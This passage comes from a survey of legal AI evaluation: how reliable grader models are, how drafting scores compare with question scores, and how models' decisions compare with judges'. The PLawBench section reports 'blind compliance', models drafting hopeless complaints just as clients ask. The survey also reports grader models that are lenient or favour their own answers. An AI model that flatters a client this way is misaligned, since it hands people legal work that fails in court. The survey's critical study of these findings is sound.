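Shi and colleagues chose Gemini 3 Pro as the grader. Its scores correlated with the experts' scores more strongly than any other model's on consultations, and nearly as strongly as the best model's on the other two tasks. The choice matters most for consultations, where GPT-5.1's scores correlated poorly with the experts' scores.

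On drafting, none of the three grader models had a correlation above 0.75 with the experts' marks. Squaring the correlations shows that the graders account for only 50% to 56% of the variation in the experts' marks. These figures also rest on only 40 drafting tasks. A lead of two or three points on these tasks could come from grading errors as easily as from better drafts.

As with Ana and Bruno, the correlations don't measure how high or low the marks are. GPT-5.2's overall scoring rate was 69.67%, but with the same correlations it might have been 60% or 75% if the experts had marked every answer.

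LexRubric allows a finer check because each of its criteria tests a single point. Its grader model made the same decision as human experts on 79.36% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.589. These figures imply that chance alone would produce agreement on about half of the criteria, and that the grader achieved a little under 60% of the possible improvement over chance. An average rubric has 19 criteria, so the grader and the experts would differ on about four of them per answer.

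Many of these differences cancel out when researchers average over hundreds of answers. The experts and the grader ranked 90% of the pairs of models in the same order (tau = 0.80). LexRubric is therefore more reliable for telling a strong model from a weak one than for scoring any single answer.

Tau between different grader models was above 0.97. As in Thailand, the models agreed with one another much more closely than with people. That would be unlikely if their errors were independent, so they probably share some errors. Adding another grader model to the panel does little to correct shared errors.

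### Three failed drafts from Poland

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* tests grading on bad drafts, which the Brazilian scripts did not allow. The examining committee marked one judgment each from GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a small Polish model. GPT-4o then marked the same judgments using the committee's criteria and the correct solution to the case. Each cell of the table gives the committee's mark first and GPT-4o's second.

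| Criterion (maximum points) | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Structure of the judgment (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Language and style (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| Total (100) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

The totals include one more criterion, worth 10 points. A draft needed 50 points to pass, and a fundamental error failed it regardless of its total. GPT-4o's totals were 63 points too high on average. GPT-4o also ranked Claude's draft above GPT-4.1's, while the committee ranked GPT-4.1's higher, so Kendall's tau over the three drafts is only 0.33.

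GPT-4o and the committee agreed fairly well on the language of the two stronger drafts. They differed most on legal provisions, for which GPT-4o gave 28 points out of 30 despite the invented and irrelevant statutes. The solution in GPT-4o's instructions also contained the correct answer on some of the points that the drafts got wrong. For example, it stated who had to pay the costs of the proceedings and how much, and the committee found that all three drafts had mishandled the costs.

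The researchers believe that GPT-4o rewarded length and polished style, but its marks offer little support for length as an explanation. It gave its highest mark to the longest draft, Claude's, which ran to over 3,500 words. But it also gave 85 points to Bielik's, which was so short that the committee found it hard to understand. GPT-4o seems to have given high marks to everything. Its totals differ by only five points from best to worst, while the committee's differ by 29.

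The study is much narrower than its title suggests. It covers one case and one grader, GPT-4o, a 2024 model that Pires and colleagues had already rejected as unsuitable for grading the Brazilian bar papers. GPT-4o had to give a single mark out of 30 for all the legal provisions together. A rubric with a separate criterion for each point of law would have made omissions harder to overlook, and newer models may be stricter.

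The committee also knew that a model had written the drafts, which may have made it harsher. The researchers had planned to hide this but could not, because the examination questions were still confidential. The members maintained that the drafts were so much worse than the human candidates' that knowing the author made no difference. Even a harsh committee would be unlikely to give a sound judgment 8 points out of 100, and citing a non-existent article is an error whoever wrote the draft.

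These results are consistent with o1's good performance on the Brazilian scripts. A grader that gave every script about 88% would be off by only 1.2 points out of 10 on the perfect criminal script and 0.65 on the labour script, and far off only on the civil one. A grader's generosity is therefore hard to detect from three passing scripts, but it shows up immediately on failing drafts.

### Four graders and no examiner

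Pires and colleagues compared the grader models for Magis-Bench, the benchmark of Brazilian examinations for judges, with each other but not with a human examiner. The four graders ranked the 23 tested models very similarly, with a Kendall's W of 0.984. Kendall's tau between two graders averaged 0.913 and was at least 0.897. Leaving out any one grader moved no model by more than two places in the ranking.

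This is strong evidence that the ranking does not depend on which of the four models does the grading. The graders agree partly because the models are easy to rank. They range from the small Qwen3-8B to Gemini 3 Pro, and almost any competent reader would rank those two correctly. The graders agreed less where the scores were close. All four put Gemini 3 Pro first and Gemini 3 Flash second, but they produced three different orders for the next three places.

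The four graders agreed less about the marks themselves, for which Pires and colleagues report no alpha. Gemini 3 Flash got an average of 6.08 from GPT-5.1 and 7.29 from Gemini 3 Pro. If the pass mark were 6, three models would pass under GPT-5.1's grading and five under Gemini 3 Pro's. Averaging the four graders' marks hides this difference and can't show which grader's standard is closest to that of the examining boards.

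When GPT-5.2 wrote answers with access to the official rubrics, they averaged 9.957, and no grader gave them less than 9.87. This shows that the graders can recognise excellent work, but GPT-5.2 could write its answers to fit the rubrics, which made them about as easy to mark as answers can be. GPT-4o would probably also have given high marks to perfect Polish judgments. It is harder to tell how many points the graders take off for a mistake.

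Researchers could easily test whether graders catch errors by planting some in those near-perfect answers. They could delete the second step of a penalty calculation, count five years instead of six in the tax case, or replace a real precedent with an invented one. The rubric sets how many points most of these errors should lose, so a grader that deducted too few would be easy to detect. The invented precedent is the best test, because a rubric that rewards correct content may have no penalty for it.

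Finally, Pires and colleagues checked for self-preference, since all four graders also marked their own answers and a model might favour its own way of writing even with the names removed. They compared each grader's mark for itself with the average mark from the other three. Claude Opus 4.5 gave itself 0.29 points less than the others did, and Gemini 3 Pro gave itself 0.62 more. Pires and colleagues attribute the second figure to general leniency, because Gemini 3 Pro gave the highest mark of the four to 19 of the 23 models. Their table supports this explanation. On average, Gemini 3 Pro marked the other 22 models about 0.54 points higher than the other graders did, so it favoured itself by less than a tenth of a point beyond its usual leniency.

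The same adjustment makes GPT-5.1 look less impartial. It scored the other four leading models 0.55 to 0.79 points lower than the other graders did, but scored itself only 0.22 points lower. It also ranked itself third, while the other graders ranked it fourth or fifth. A bias of this size would not change the overall picture, because it affects only a quarter of one model's average. But a benchmark with GPT-5.1 as its only grader could rank that model too high.

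None of these checks involves a lawyer. The Thai and Chinese results suggest that four models can agree closely with one another but differ from the experts, and the Polish result shows how large the difference can be with a weaker grader and a coarser rubric. Magis-Bench has newer graders and detailed official rubrics, so its marks are probably much better than GPT-4o's were. Its ranking of widely separated models is credible, but nobody has tested whether its marks are too high or too low. The boards have already marked thousands of candidates' judgments, including many that failed. If a court released a few dozen of them with their marks, researchers could compare the graders' marks with the boards'.

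## Whether models score lower on drafting than on questions

On Magis-Bench and PLawBench, which include both questions and drafting tasks, models scored lower on average when they had to write a complete legal document. Comparing the two kinds of task within one benchmark gives better evidence of a drafting gap than comparing scores from separate benchmarks, because an overly generous grader doesn't change the gap if it is equally generous to both.

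### Questions and judgments from the same examinations

Pires and colleagues tested 23 models on Magis-Bench in 2026. The models averaged 4.68 out of 10 on discursive questions, 4.39 on criminal judgments and 3.89 on civil judgments. The two kinds of judgment together average 4.14, about half a point below the questions, but the gap between criminal and civil judgments is almost as large.

These figures come from only eight civil and eight criminal papers, and Pires and colleagues give no uncertainty interval for the gap. One unusually hard civil paper, on which models scored two points lower than on the others, would lower the civil average by a quarter of a point.

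The published averages are also inconsistent with each other. Pires and colleagues describe a model's overall score as the mean over all 74 questions. The published averages of 4.68 for the 58 discursive questions and 4.14 for the 16 judgments imply an overall mean of 4.56 for the 23 models, but their published overall scores average 4.35. If the overall scores and the figures for judgments are right, the discursive questions averaged 4.41, about the same as the criminal judgments. Alternatively, 4.68 could be right if the overall score gives judgments more weight than their number suggests.

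An average over models as different as Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 Pro is also a poor guide to how the strongest ones perform. Weak models may produce all of the gap, for instance because they struggle to keep a long document coherent. The paper reports the split only for all 23 models together, but Pires and colleagues released the models' answers and the evaluation code, which should let other researchers compare questions and judgments for the top five alone.

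### Complaints and defences

PLawBench, the Chinese benchmark of lawyers' work, has scores for each model. In its 40 drafting tasks, models write a statement of claim (a complaint) or a statement of defence. The table gives scoring rates from January 2026 for six of the 24 models that Shi and colleagues tested, and the average of all 24. Newer models have since overtaken these models.

| Model | Case analysis | Drafting | Complaints only | Defences only |
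|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | 68.5% | 61.1% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.4% | 68.6% | 58.3% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 65.0% | 66.1% | 63.8% | 68.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.0% | 62.3% | 56.5% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 67.2% | 53.4% | 49.3% | 57.4% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 41.7% | 17.9% | 17.8% | 17.9% |
| Average of 24 models | 60.5% | 51.4% | 44.5% | 57.5% |

Of the 24 models, 21 scored lower on drafting than on case analysis. The exceptions are the first three in the table, though GPT-5.2 is probably one of them only because of an apparent misprint in its drafting score. The other two, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, are among the strongest in the test, so the gap may be closing among the strongest models.

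Most of the gap comes from the complaints. All 24 models scored lower on complaints than on case analyses, by 16 points on average. The average gap for defences was only 3 points, and nine models did at least as well on defences as on case analyses. Only Qwen-8B, a small model, scored higher on complaints than on defences.

Shi and colleagues attribute the low scores for complaints to "blind compliance". The clients in these tasks often want something unsound, such as a lawsuit in the wrong court or a claim that someone else would have to bring, and the model writes what they ask for. Suppose Rosa Lima's sister, who never signed the lease, asked a chatbot to draft a claim for the deposit in her own name. A compliant model would write a tidy complaint that the court would have to reject. A defendant's lawyer has less opportunity to make this mistake, because the plaintiff has already chosen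 the court, the parties and the claims, and also has a reason to look for flaws in those choices.

The evidence for this explanation is 183 low-scoring drafts that the researchers examined. Models from all six families in the analysis misapplied the law, for instance by relying on outdated provisions, and were poor at checking jurisdiction. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen3-Max were more prone than GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 to follow a client's unsound instructions. This fits Qwen3-Max's scores, which are among the best for case analysis but 14 points lower for drafting. Some drafts also accepted unreasonable demands, left out claims the client could lawfully have made, or failed to answer the plaintiff's points one by one.

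Shi and colleagues report which types of error each model made, but not how often it made them in complaints and in defences. Their explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require counting the errors in each type of document.

Evaluators in India assessed consumer complaints drafted by chatbots and by human experts for *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India*. They found that Claude met the formal requirements very well but sometimes missed the context, and they often praised the human drafts for their "strategic framing".

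### Consultations, examinations and multiple choice

On *LexRubric*, 14 of the 18 models scored higher on examination questions than on consultations, by 2 to 15 points. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 81.6% on examination questions and 72.8% on consultations. The *LexRubric* paper suggests that examination questions suit the models' legal knowledge and structured reasoning, while consultations have longer and more varied contexts, from which a model must work out what the user wants. But the paper also reports that consultation questions are shorter, averaging 819 characters against 1,015 for examination questions.

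GPT-5.2, by contrast, scored lower on examination questions (54.3%) than on consultations (57.2%). So did Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the two Saul legal models, which were built mainly for other legal systems. These four are the only non-Chinese models in the test. The Chinese models may therefore have done better on examination questions more because of their training, which probably included more Chinese law and examination material, than because of the type of task.

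Consultations were also more likely than examination questions to be hard for every model. The scores on the hard subset imply that it has 103 consultations (22% of the total) and 14 examination questions (8%). Within this subset, the difference between the two types mostly disappears for the strongest models. Qwen3.6-Max-Preview scored 51.5% on the consultations and 50.0% on the examination questions.

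Comparisons between multiple-choice and written scores depend on how many options the multiple-choice questions have. For *LEXam*, a benchmark of Zurich law examinations, Fan and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 on both. The models averaged 57.3 out of 100 on written answers. On multiple-choice questions they averaged 58.2% with four options, 41.8% with eight, 33.1% with 16 and 25.0% with 32. Their written scores were therefore about the same as their multiple-choice scores with four options, but much higher than those with 32.

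Guessing explains only part of the fall. If we subtract the share of answers a guesser would get right and rescale, the average is still 44% with four options and 23% with 32. The two sets of questions also come from different courses, and the open score depends on Fan and colleagues' rule of keeping the lowest of three graders' marks. In the Korean bar benchmark, Oh found that models did particularly badly on the essays, but rubric scores and percentages of correct options are no easier to compare there.

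Models' scores also differ less on multiple-choice questions than on drafting. Laitz and colleagues tested ten models or settings on 13 Brazilian multiple-choice examinations, which cover subjects such as medicine and accounting as well as law. All ten scored between 82% and 95%. On *Magis-Bench*, the same ten scored between 4.5 and 7.8 out of 10.

### Harder legal work

Models may score lower on drafting than on answering questions because drafting is harder legal work, because a long document gives them more chances to omit something, because the rubric is stricter, or because graders treat documents differently from answers. More than one of these explanations could be true.

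The 13-point difference between complaints and defences is good evidence that scores depend on the legal work involved. Both are complete documents, and Shi and colleagues used the same length limit, error deductions and grader for each, so the difference must come largely from what each document requires or from the criteria that the experts wrote for it. The rubric for a complaint covers the right court, the right parties, the most favourable legal basis, a complete list of claims, correct sums and a list of evidence. The drafter has to decide each of these from the client's story.

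PLawBench's drafting prompts include the client's confused account of the facts, which also makes the task harder. These prompts average 2,574 characters, compared with 692 for the clearer case analyses. Differences in scores between the two tasks may therefore partly reflect how clearly the facts are presented.

Shi and colleagues print one of their consultation cases both as the client's account and as an examination version. In the client's account, a woman named Qiao got a job as a general manager's assistant in 2017 through a childhood friend and never received a salary. She points to the company's payments for her social insurance as proof that it employed her. The examination version adds that the friend was her boyfriend, that she bore the cost of the insurance herself, and that the company kept no attendance record for her. These facts make her claims, which total 290,000 yuan, look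 much weaker. A model could analyse the examination version correctly and still draft a hopeless complaint from the client's account. Shi and colleagues do not report how models do on the two versions.

Answering questions and drafting judgments overlap here. One of PLawBench's case analyses concerns whether a seller of cryptocurrency mining machines must return 50,000 yuan to a buyer who refused delivery of the wrong model. The language model that Shi and colleagues discuss analysed the breach of contract without first addressing whether a contract to trade in such machines was valid. The question doesn't mention validity, so the language model had to find the issue itself, as a judge would.

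When case analyses earned points for reasoning only if the steps were in the right order, the reasoning scores of top models such as Gemini and GPT-5 fell by 6% to 8%. Order matters in a judgment too, but this scoring is also stricter, so we can't tell whether the scores fell because the task was harder or because the scoring was stricter.

Results on bar examinations suggest that having to write a complete document does not by itself lower scores much. In Brazil, the document is worth 5 of the 10 points. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 9.05 on the Brazilian examinations, according to Laitz and colleagues. It therefore earned at least 81% of the points for the documents, even if it lost none elsewhere. The same model did worse on the examinations for judges, so the difficulty of the law and of the decision probably matters more than the format.

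### More to leave out

A longer document does not by itself lower the share of points a model earns, though it gives the model more chances to omit something. A model that meets each criterion with a probability of 0.7 will average about 70% whether the rubric has 10 equally weighted criteria or 25. Length lowers the expected score only under all-or-nothing marking, or if a model becomes more likely to miss each point when it has to handle many at once.

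Longer rubrics may lower scores, and the benchmarks where models scored lower on the longer task are consistent with this. PLawBench has about 23 rubric items per drafting task and 14 per case analysis, and *LexRubric* has 22.4 criteria per consultation and 9.9 per examination question. However, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher on *LexRubric*'s consultations than on its examination questions.

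PLawBench also limits each draft to between 2,500 and 3,000 characters, or roughly 110 to 130 per rubric item, but its instructions for case analyses set no limit. The judgments in CaseGen, the Chinese benchmark that splits drafting into stages, average more than 5,000 characters. A model may therefore leave out a claim or an item of evidence for lack of space. Running the same tasks with a higher limit would show how often this happens.

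Magis-Bench gives models a different kind of help on discursive questions. The model receives the parts of a question one at a time, and each part directs it to a point of law. For a judgment, the model must deal with the whole case in a single document.

GPT-5.2 wrote near-perfect answers when Pires and colleagues gave it the official rubrics, which shows that models can manage a document of this size. Even if every lost point fell on the 16 judgments, those judgments would have averaged about 9.8. The model could therefore write a judgment that covered nearly everything the examiners wanted when told what that was. This test doesn't show whether a model loses track of points when it has to draw up the list itself.

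### Stricter rubrics

PLawBench marks drafts more severely than case analyses. A draft loses 10 points for each wrong citation, 10 for being the wrong type of document, and 10 for each failure of format, wording or completeness, down to a minimum of zero. The printed rubrics for case analyses have no such deductions, so a complaint loses 10 points for citing the wrong article, while an analysis loses at most 5.

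If these deductions explained the gap, models that know the statutes badly should lose the most on drafting, but only some do. GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 15.8% and 21.6% for statutes in the case analyses, and their drafting scores were 24 and 19 points below their case analysis scores. But GPT-5 scored only 34.2% for statutes, well below Qwen3-Max's 45.1%, and was still one of the two best drafters. This check is rough, because a model gets the 10-point deduction for inventing an article but not for leaving one out. Shi and colleagues could settle the question by recalculating the drafting scores without the deductions.

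The Brazilian rubrics can penalize a single mistake more heavily in a judgment than in a discursive question. A candidate who wrongly accepts an objection to jurisdiction can lose most of the points for the rest of the judgment, while a wrong answer to one discursive question doesn't affect the score on the next. A model that makes the same number of legal mistakes in both formats can therefore score lower on judgments.

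Tasks scored with the same formula may still use different criteria. In *LexRubric*, completeness makes up 13% of the criteria for consultations and 5% for examination questions. Ethics and safety, which covers misleading or overconfident advice, makes up 5% for consultations and less than 1% for examination questions. Kimi K2.6 scored 42.6% on ethics and safety and 79.1% on reasoning, so it will score lower on a rubric with more safety criteria, even if its legal reasoning is equally good.

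### Graders that treat formats differently

Grader models may be more generous or more severe with documents than with answers, and the evidence points in both directions. Pires and colleagues published marks for three real scripts from the Brazilian bar examination. On average, o1 gave the documents 0.43 points out of 5 more than the examiners did, but gave the questions almost exactly the same marks as the examiners. A grader like this would make the gap between drafting and question scores look smaller than it is. In CaseGen, by contrast, GPT-4o gave the result section of a judgment lower marks than legal experts did, which would make the gap look larger.

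For consultations and case analyses, PLawBench instructs its grader to match the answer against the rubric literally and explains when to give partial credit. The drafting prompt that Shi and colleagues print mostly repeats the instructions to the drafter, then asks for a score based on the rubric. It doesn't specify how literally to read each rubric item, so the grader may be stricter or more lenient on drafting than on the other tasks.

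The validation data could show how much of the nine-point gap between drafts and case analyses comes from the grader. The experts and Gemini 3 Pro marked the same ten complaints, ten defences and sample of case analyses, but Shi and colleagues report only how well the marks correlate. If Gemini 3 Pro's marks were five points below the experts' on drafts and level with them on analyses, about half of the gap would come from the grader.

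The evidence is better for examination answers. Fan and colleagues had three legal experts mark 50 answers from the Zurich examinations and compared each expert with the combined grader models. On 34 to 37 of the 50 answers, depending on the expert, the models' mark was closer than the expert's to the average of the other two experts' marks. But the experts' marks differed by almost two points out of 10 on average, and a result for examination answers does not carry over to complete judgments.

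### One case in four versions

In every comparison above, the questions and the drafting tasks concern different cases, so more than the type of task varies. A better experiment would use the same case and legal points throughout, as in these four versions of the Lima dispute.

| Version | The model receives | The model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Separate questions | The facts, and a question on each of the time limit, the door, the walls, the distress and the final sum | Five short answers |
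| One open question | The facts, and "What can Lima recover, and why?" | One reasoned answer |
| Guided judgment | The facts, a list of the same five points, and an instruction to give judgment | A complete judgment |
| Unguided judgment | The facts and an instruction to give judgment | A complete judgment |

If a model does well on the separate questions and the guided judgment but badly on the other two, it has trouble finding the issues, and would have the same trouble in a letter of advice. If it does badly on both judgments, even with the list of issues, it has trouble with drafting. A third set of prompts could replace the tidy facts with Lima's own confused account, to measure how much of PLawBench's gap comes from how clients describe their cases.

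The graders should first apply the same atomic criteria, such as "refuses the deduction for the walls, as ordinary wear", to all four versions. They should separately score the requirements that apply only to a judgment, such as its operative part and form. The difference between the two totals would show how much the stricter rubric lowers the score.

Follow-on errors need a separate rule. The simplest is to tell the model, in every version, to decide the remaining issues even if it holds that Lima sued too late.

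To test whether the format affects the grader's marks, researchers could cut a finished judgment into passages and submit them, word for word, as answers to the separate questions. The legal content would be identical, so any difference in the marks would come from the grader. Lawyers should also mark some of the texts in both forms, since the format may affect their marks and a grader model's differently.

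The 16 judgment papers in Magis-Bench would be a convenient start, because their official rubrics already divide each case into issues. TRF2's tax dispute, for example, would become five questions, one for each of the company's objections. But 16 cases are too few to find a small gap. If the difference between a model's scores on two versions of the same case had a standard deviation of 2 points out of 10, an experiment with 16 cases would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 1.4 points. To have the same chance of detecting a gap of half a point, about the size that Pires and colleagues report, it would need roughly 125 cases.

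## Language models compared with human judges

Legal scholars run experiments on judges. They write several versions of one case, changing one feature at a time, and see which changes alter the decision. Some researchers have given the same case files to language models and compared the models' decisions with the judges'.

### A war-crimes appeal in four versions

In 2016 the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn asked 31 US federal judges to decide an appeal modelled on a real one. In the real case, an international tribunal convicted Momčilo Perišić, who headed the Yugoslav army, of aiding crimes by Serb forces against Muslim civilians. Its appeals chamber overturned the conviction in 2013 because the prosecution had not proved that he had "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

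In the experiment, the judges had to decide whether to uphold or reverse the conviction of an invented defendant. Some read about Ante Horvat, who regretted the war and joined a reconciliation commission, and others about Borislav Vuković, who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. Half received a precedent that supported the conviction because it did not require specific direction, and the rest received an older one that supported reversal because it did.

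In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, each of the four versions of the case 25 times. The trial judgment was too long for the model, so GPT-4o first summarised it and the precedent. Spamann and Klöhn had also tested 91 law students. The table shows the share of decisions that upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences and regression results that Posner and Saran publish.

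| Defendant | Precedent supports | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat (remorseful) | Conviction | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Vuković (unrepentant) | Conviction | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Horvat | Reversal | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Vuković | Reversal | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The defendant's character did not significantly affect the decisions of GPT-4o or the students, but the judges were much more likely to uphold Vuković's conviction than Horvat's. Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o applies precedent correctly. This overstates the result, because the model still upheld 38 of 50 convictions when the precedent supported reversal. Posner and Saran suspect the model has learned that appeal courts uphold most decisions.

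The judges' figures are rough because each is based on about eight people. Oddly, the judges upheld Horvat's conviction twice as often when the precedent was against it as when the precedent supported it.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they told it that real judges consider sympathy, it mentioned Horvat's reconciliation work but dismissed it as irrelevant to his guilt. The defendant's character affected its decisions only when they asked it to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar. But by their account, it then agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic, the opposite of what the judges did.

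They also ran the experiment 14 more times with other models and settings, and 12 of these runs gave results closer to the students' than to the judges'. A few models did favour the sympathetic defendant. Posner and Saran suggest that summarising had removed the cues to sympathy from GPT-4o's material, but they also report that those cues appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

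### Better or worse than a judge

Whether GPT-4o did better than the judges depends on how judges should decide cases. Formalists think a judge should apply the law and disregard everything else. Realists think judges are right to depart from a rule when it would lead to a bad result, so they would consider a model that never does so a worse judge than the humans.

Posner and Saran discuss a 2018 study of bail that seems to favour formalism. New York judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will flee, but many also weigh the seriousness of the charge. A statistical model given the same information as the judges predicted flight better, and the study estimated that using it could cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime. Posner and Saran reply that few legal questions depend on a single measurable quantity.

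Their main argument against GPT-4o is that it decided like the students, so anyone who thinks it a better judge than the professionals must think law students are better judges too. This argument is weaker than it looks, because students may be better at following a precedent in a one-hour exercise and still be worse at everything else a judge does.

The judges' departures are also hard to defend as wisdom. Remorse may justify a lighter penalty, but the question on appeal was whether the crime requires specific direction, and the answer should not depend on who the defendant is. Posner and Saran note that a judge might take remorse as a sign that Horvat lacked criminal intent, but no judge gave that reason.

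Posner and Saran would let AI decide only low-stakes disputes governed by mechanical rules, subject to review by human judges. In an earlier summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), they argued that AI should support human judges and not try to reproduce their decisions.

A much larger study suggests that a model's formalism depends heavily on its instructions. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The people balanced the legal rule against the justice of the case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. A court using such a model would therefore choose between these extremes when it wrote the prompt.

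### A road accident and a cap on damages

War-crimes appeals are rare, so Posner and Saran repeated the comparison with an ordinary case for *Silicon Formalism*. A woman is severely injured in a crash while her friend is driving, and a court values her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Kansas law, as the experiment presents it, caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap. The judge must decide which state's law applies.

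Which state's law applies depends on where the court sits. Wyoming courts apply the law of the place of the accident. South Dakota courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, assumed in the experiment to be the state where both parties lived. Klerman and Spamann, who ran the original experiment, varied the court, the place of the accident and which party was more sympathetic, and gave the resulting eight versions to 61 federal judges. GPT-5 decided each version 25 times.

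GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, while the judges did so in 52% of cases. Sympathy had no significant effect on either. The judges seem instead to have disliked the cap, which they applied in 31% of cases although the law called for it in 46%.

Some of these departures may not be errors. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's test allows only one answer. One judge chose Kansas because the car rental, the accident and the medical treatment all took place there, and thought the parties' shared home state trivial by comparison. This arguable decision counts as wrong in the experiment, much as it would if scored against a single reference judgment.

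Wyoming's rule gives judges no such discretion. Yet when the accident was in Kansas and the injured woman was the more sympathetic party, only a third of the judges applied the cap. That figure is uncertain because so few judges saw each version. The judges had 50 minutes and no clerks, so they may do better in court.

Gemini 3 Pro also gave the expected answer every time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 92% of runs and GPT-4o in 90%. GPT-4.1 scored 50%, almost the same as the judges, but for a different reason. It chose the parties' home state whichever court was hearing the case, so it was always right in South Dakota and always wrong in Wyoming. Newer models have since superseded all of these. The perfect scores show that a model can apply a rule when the file contains both sides' arguments and all the authorities, but they don't show that it could find the rule itself.

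### Less spread in penalties

Setting a penalty leaves more room for disagreement than choosing between two states' laws. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), 123 retired judges set penalties in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. GPT, Gemini and Claude models were tested on the same cases with three kinds of prompt: instructions alone, instructions with worked examples, and a request to reason step by step.

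The models' penalties varied significantly less than the judges'. Nobody knows the correct penalty in an invented case, so the researchers used the judges' average as the standard. Every model came closer to that average than the judges typically did. The researchers conclude that well-prompted models can set penalties more accurately than judges, because they reason that a model that does better even by this modest standard must be closer to any plausible correct penalty.

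That conclusion follows only if the right penalty lies near the judges' average, which the study assumes and cannot test. Suppose five judges impose 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years for the same crime. Their average is 8 years, and their penalties differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A model that always answers 10 years is 2 years away from that average, so it counts as more accurate than the judges, although it gives every defendant two years more than the judges' average. If the right penalty were 4 years, the model would be off by 6 years and the judges by 4 on average.

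Less spread in prison sentences reduces one kind of unfairness, in which two people who commit the same crime in the same circumstances get different terms because they drew different judges. Some of the variation among judges also has indefensible causes. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a finding that judges imposed longer terms on juveniles in the week after Louisiana State University's football team unexpectedly lost.

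But a model can be consistent and still unfair. The errors of many judges partly cancel out across a court system, whereas one model used everywhere would repeat its error in every case. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* found that GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as mock jurors in sexual assault cases, were more consistent than people and less likely to convict, but showed the same psychological biases.

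Models can also decide the same case differently. When Posner and Saran later reran their war-crimes experiment with identical settings, GPT-4o changed its decision in 24 of the 100 runs, although the overall pattern stayed the same.

Judges' decisions may also vary more in experiments than in court. *Noise in judicial decision-making* (2026) points out that most attempts to measure this variation gave short invented cases to small, mixed groups of judges who had nothing at stake. It instead uses the results of a Polish examination for early-career judges, who have 390 minutes to complete it.

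Comparisons with real decisions give mixed results. In *Comparing AI and Human judges*, a pilot study of criminal cases, the models' penalties correlated strongly with the courts', but this doesn't show whether they were too high or too low overall. In *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making*, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini agreed with the human decision in 56% to 68% of 150 Israeli parole cases, and leaned more towards rehabilitation. If each case is a choice between release and refusal, random guessing would agree in about half.

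### Changing facts that should not matter

A fair decision should stay the same when only a legally irrelevant fact changes. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models meet this standard in Chinese criminal cases. They took 1,100 real judgments and changed one trait at a time, such as the defendant's sex, the victim's age or the judge's age. The 65 traits have 161 possible values in all, which gave 177,100 versions of the facts. Lawyers removed cases in which a trait matters legally, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case. Sixteen models then set a penalty for each version without seeing the others.

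Two of the three things Hu and colleagues measure are inconsistency and bias. Inconsistency is the share of cases in which changing a trait changes the model's answer. Bias is a change in a consistent direction. If a model gives a woman two months less than a man in one case and two months more in the next, it is inconsistent but not biased. To find bias, Hu and colleagues test whether each value of a trait lengthens or shortens the prison term. They compare each case only with its own altered versions, so that differences between crimes don't affect the result.

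Checking for bias requires 96 statistical tests per model, because one value of each trait serves as the baseline. At the usual 5% threshold, about five tests would appear significant by chance. Hu and colleagues therefore count a model as biased only if it has more significant results than chance would explain.

The third measure, imbalanced inaccuracy, compares how far the model's prison terms are from the court's for different groups. If the court imposed 150 months, a model that gives a man 100 months and a woman 200 is biased, but its error is 50 months for both. A model that gives the man 150 months and the woman 200 is biased and also less accurate for women.

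With the models on their most repeatable setting, changing a trait such as the defendant's wealth altered the answer in more than 15% of cases on average. Of the 15 models tested on that setting, 14 were biased and 14 were less accurate for some groups than for others. The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in most models, but the victim's age did in only one. Women generally received shorter terms in models where sex had an effect, and defendants registered in rural areas received longer ones in models where household registration did. Earlier studies found both patterns in real courts.

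The models that came closest to the courts' actual prison terms also had more biases. They may have learned the courts' habits, including the unfair ones. If so, a model could improve its score on a benchmark such as JuDGE, which rewards closeness to the court's penalty, partly by reproducing the court's prejudices. Overall accuracy was poor, with an average error of about 65 months, or 219% of the actual term. A predicted term that is too short can be at most 100% off, so some predictions must have been more than three times the actual term.

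The main results give the number of traits that had an effect but not how many months each added, and with this many cases even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. Some traits may also be informative about the crime. Higher courts usually try more serious crimes, so a model that raises the penalty when the file names a higher court may be guessing that the crime was more serious. This is still wrong when the facts are identical, but it differs from prejudice against the poor. Most of the models were small or medium-sized and did not use extended reasoning.

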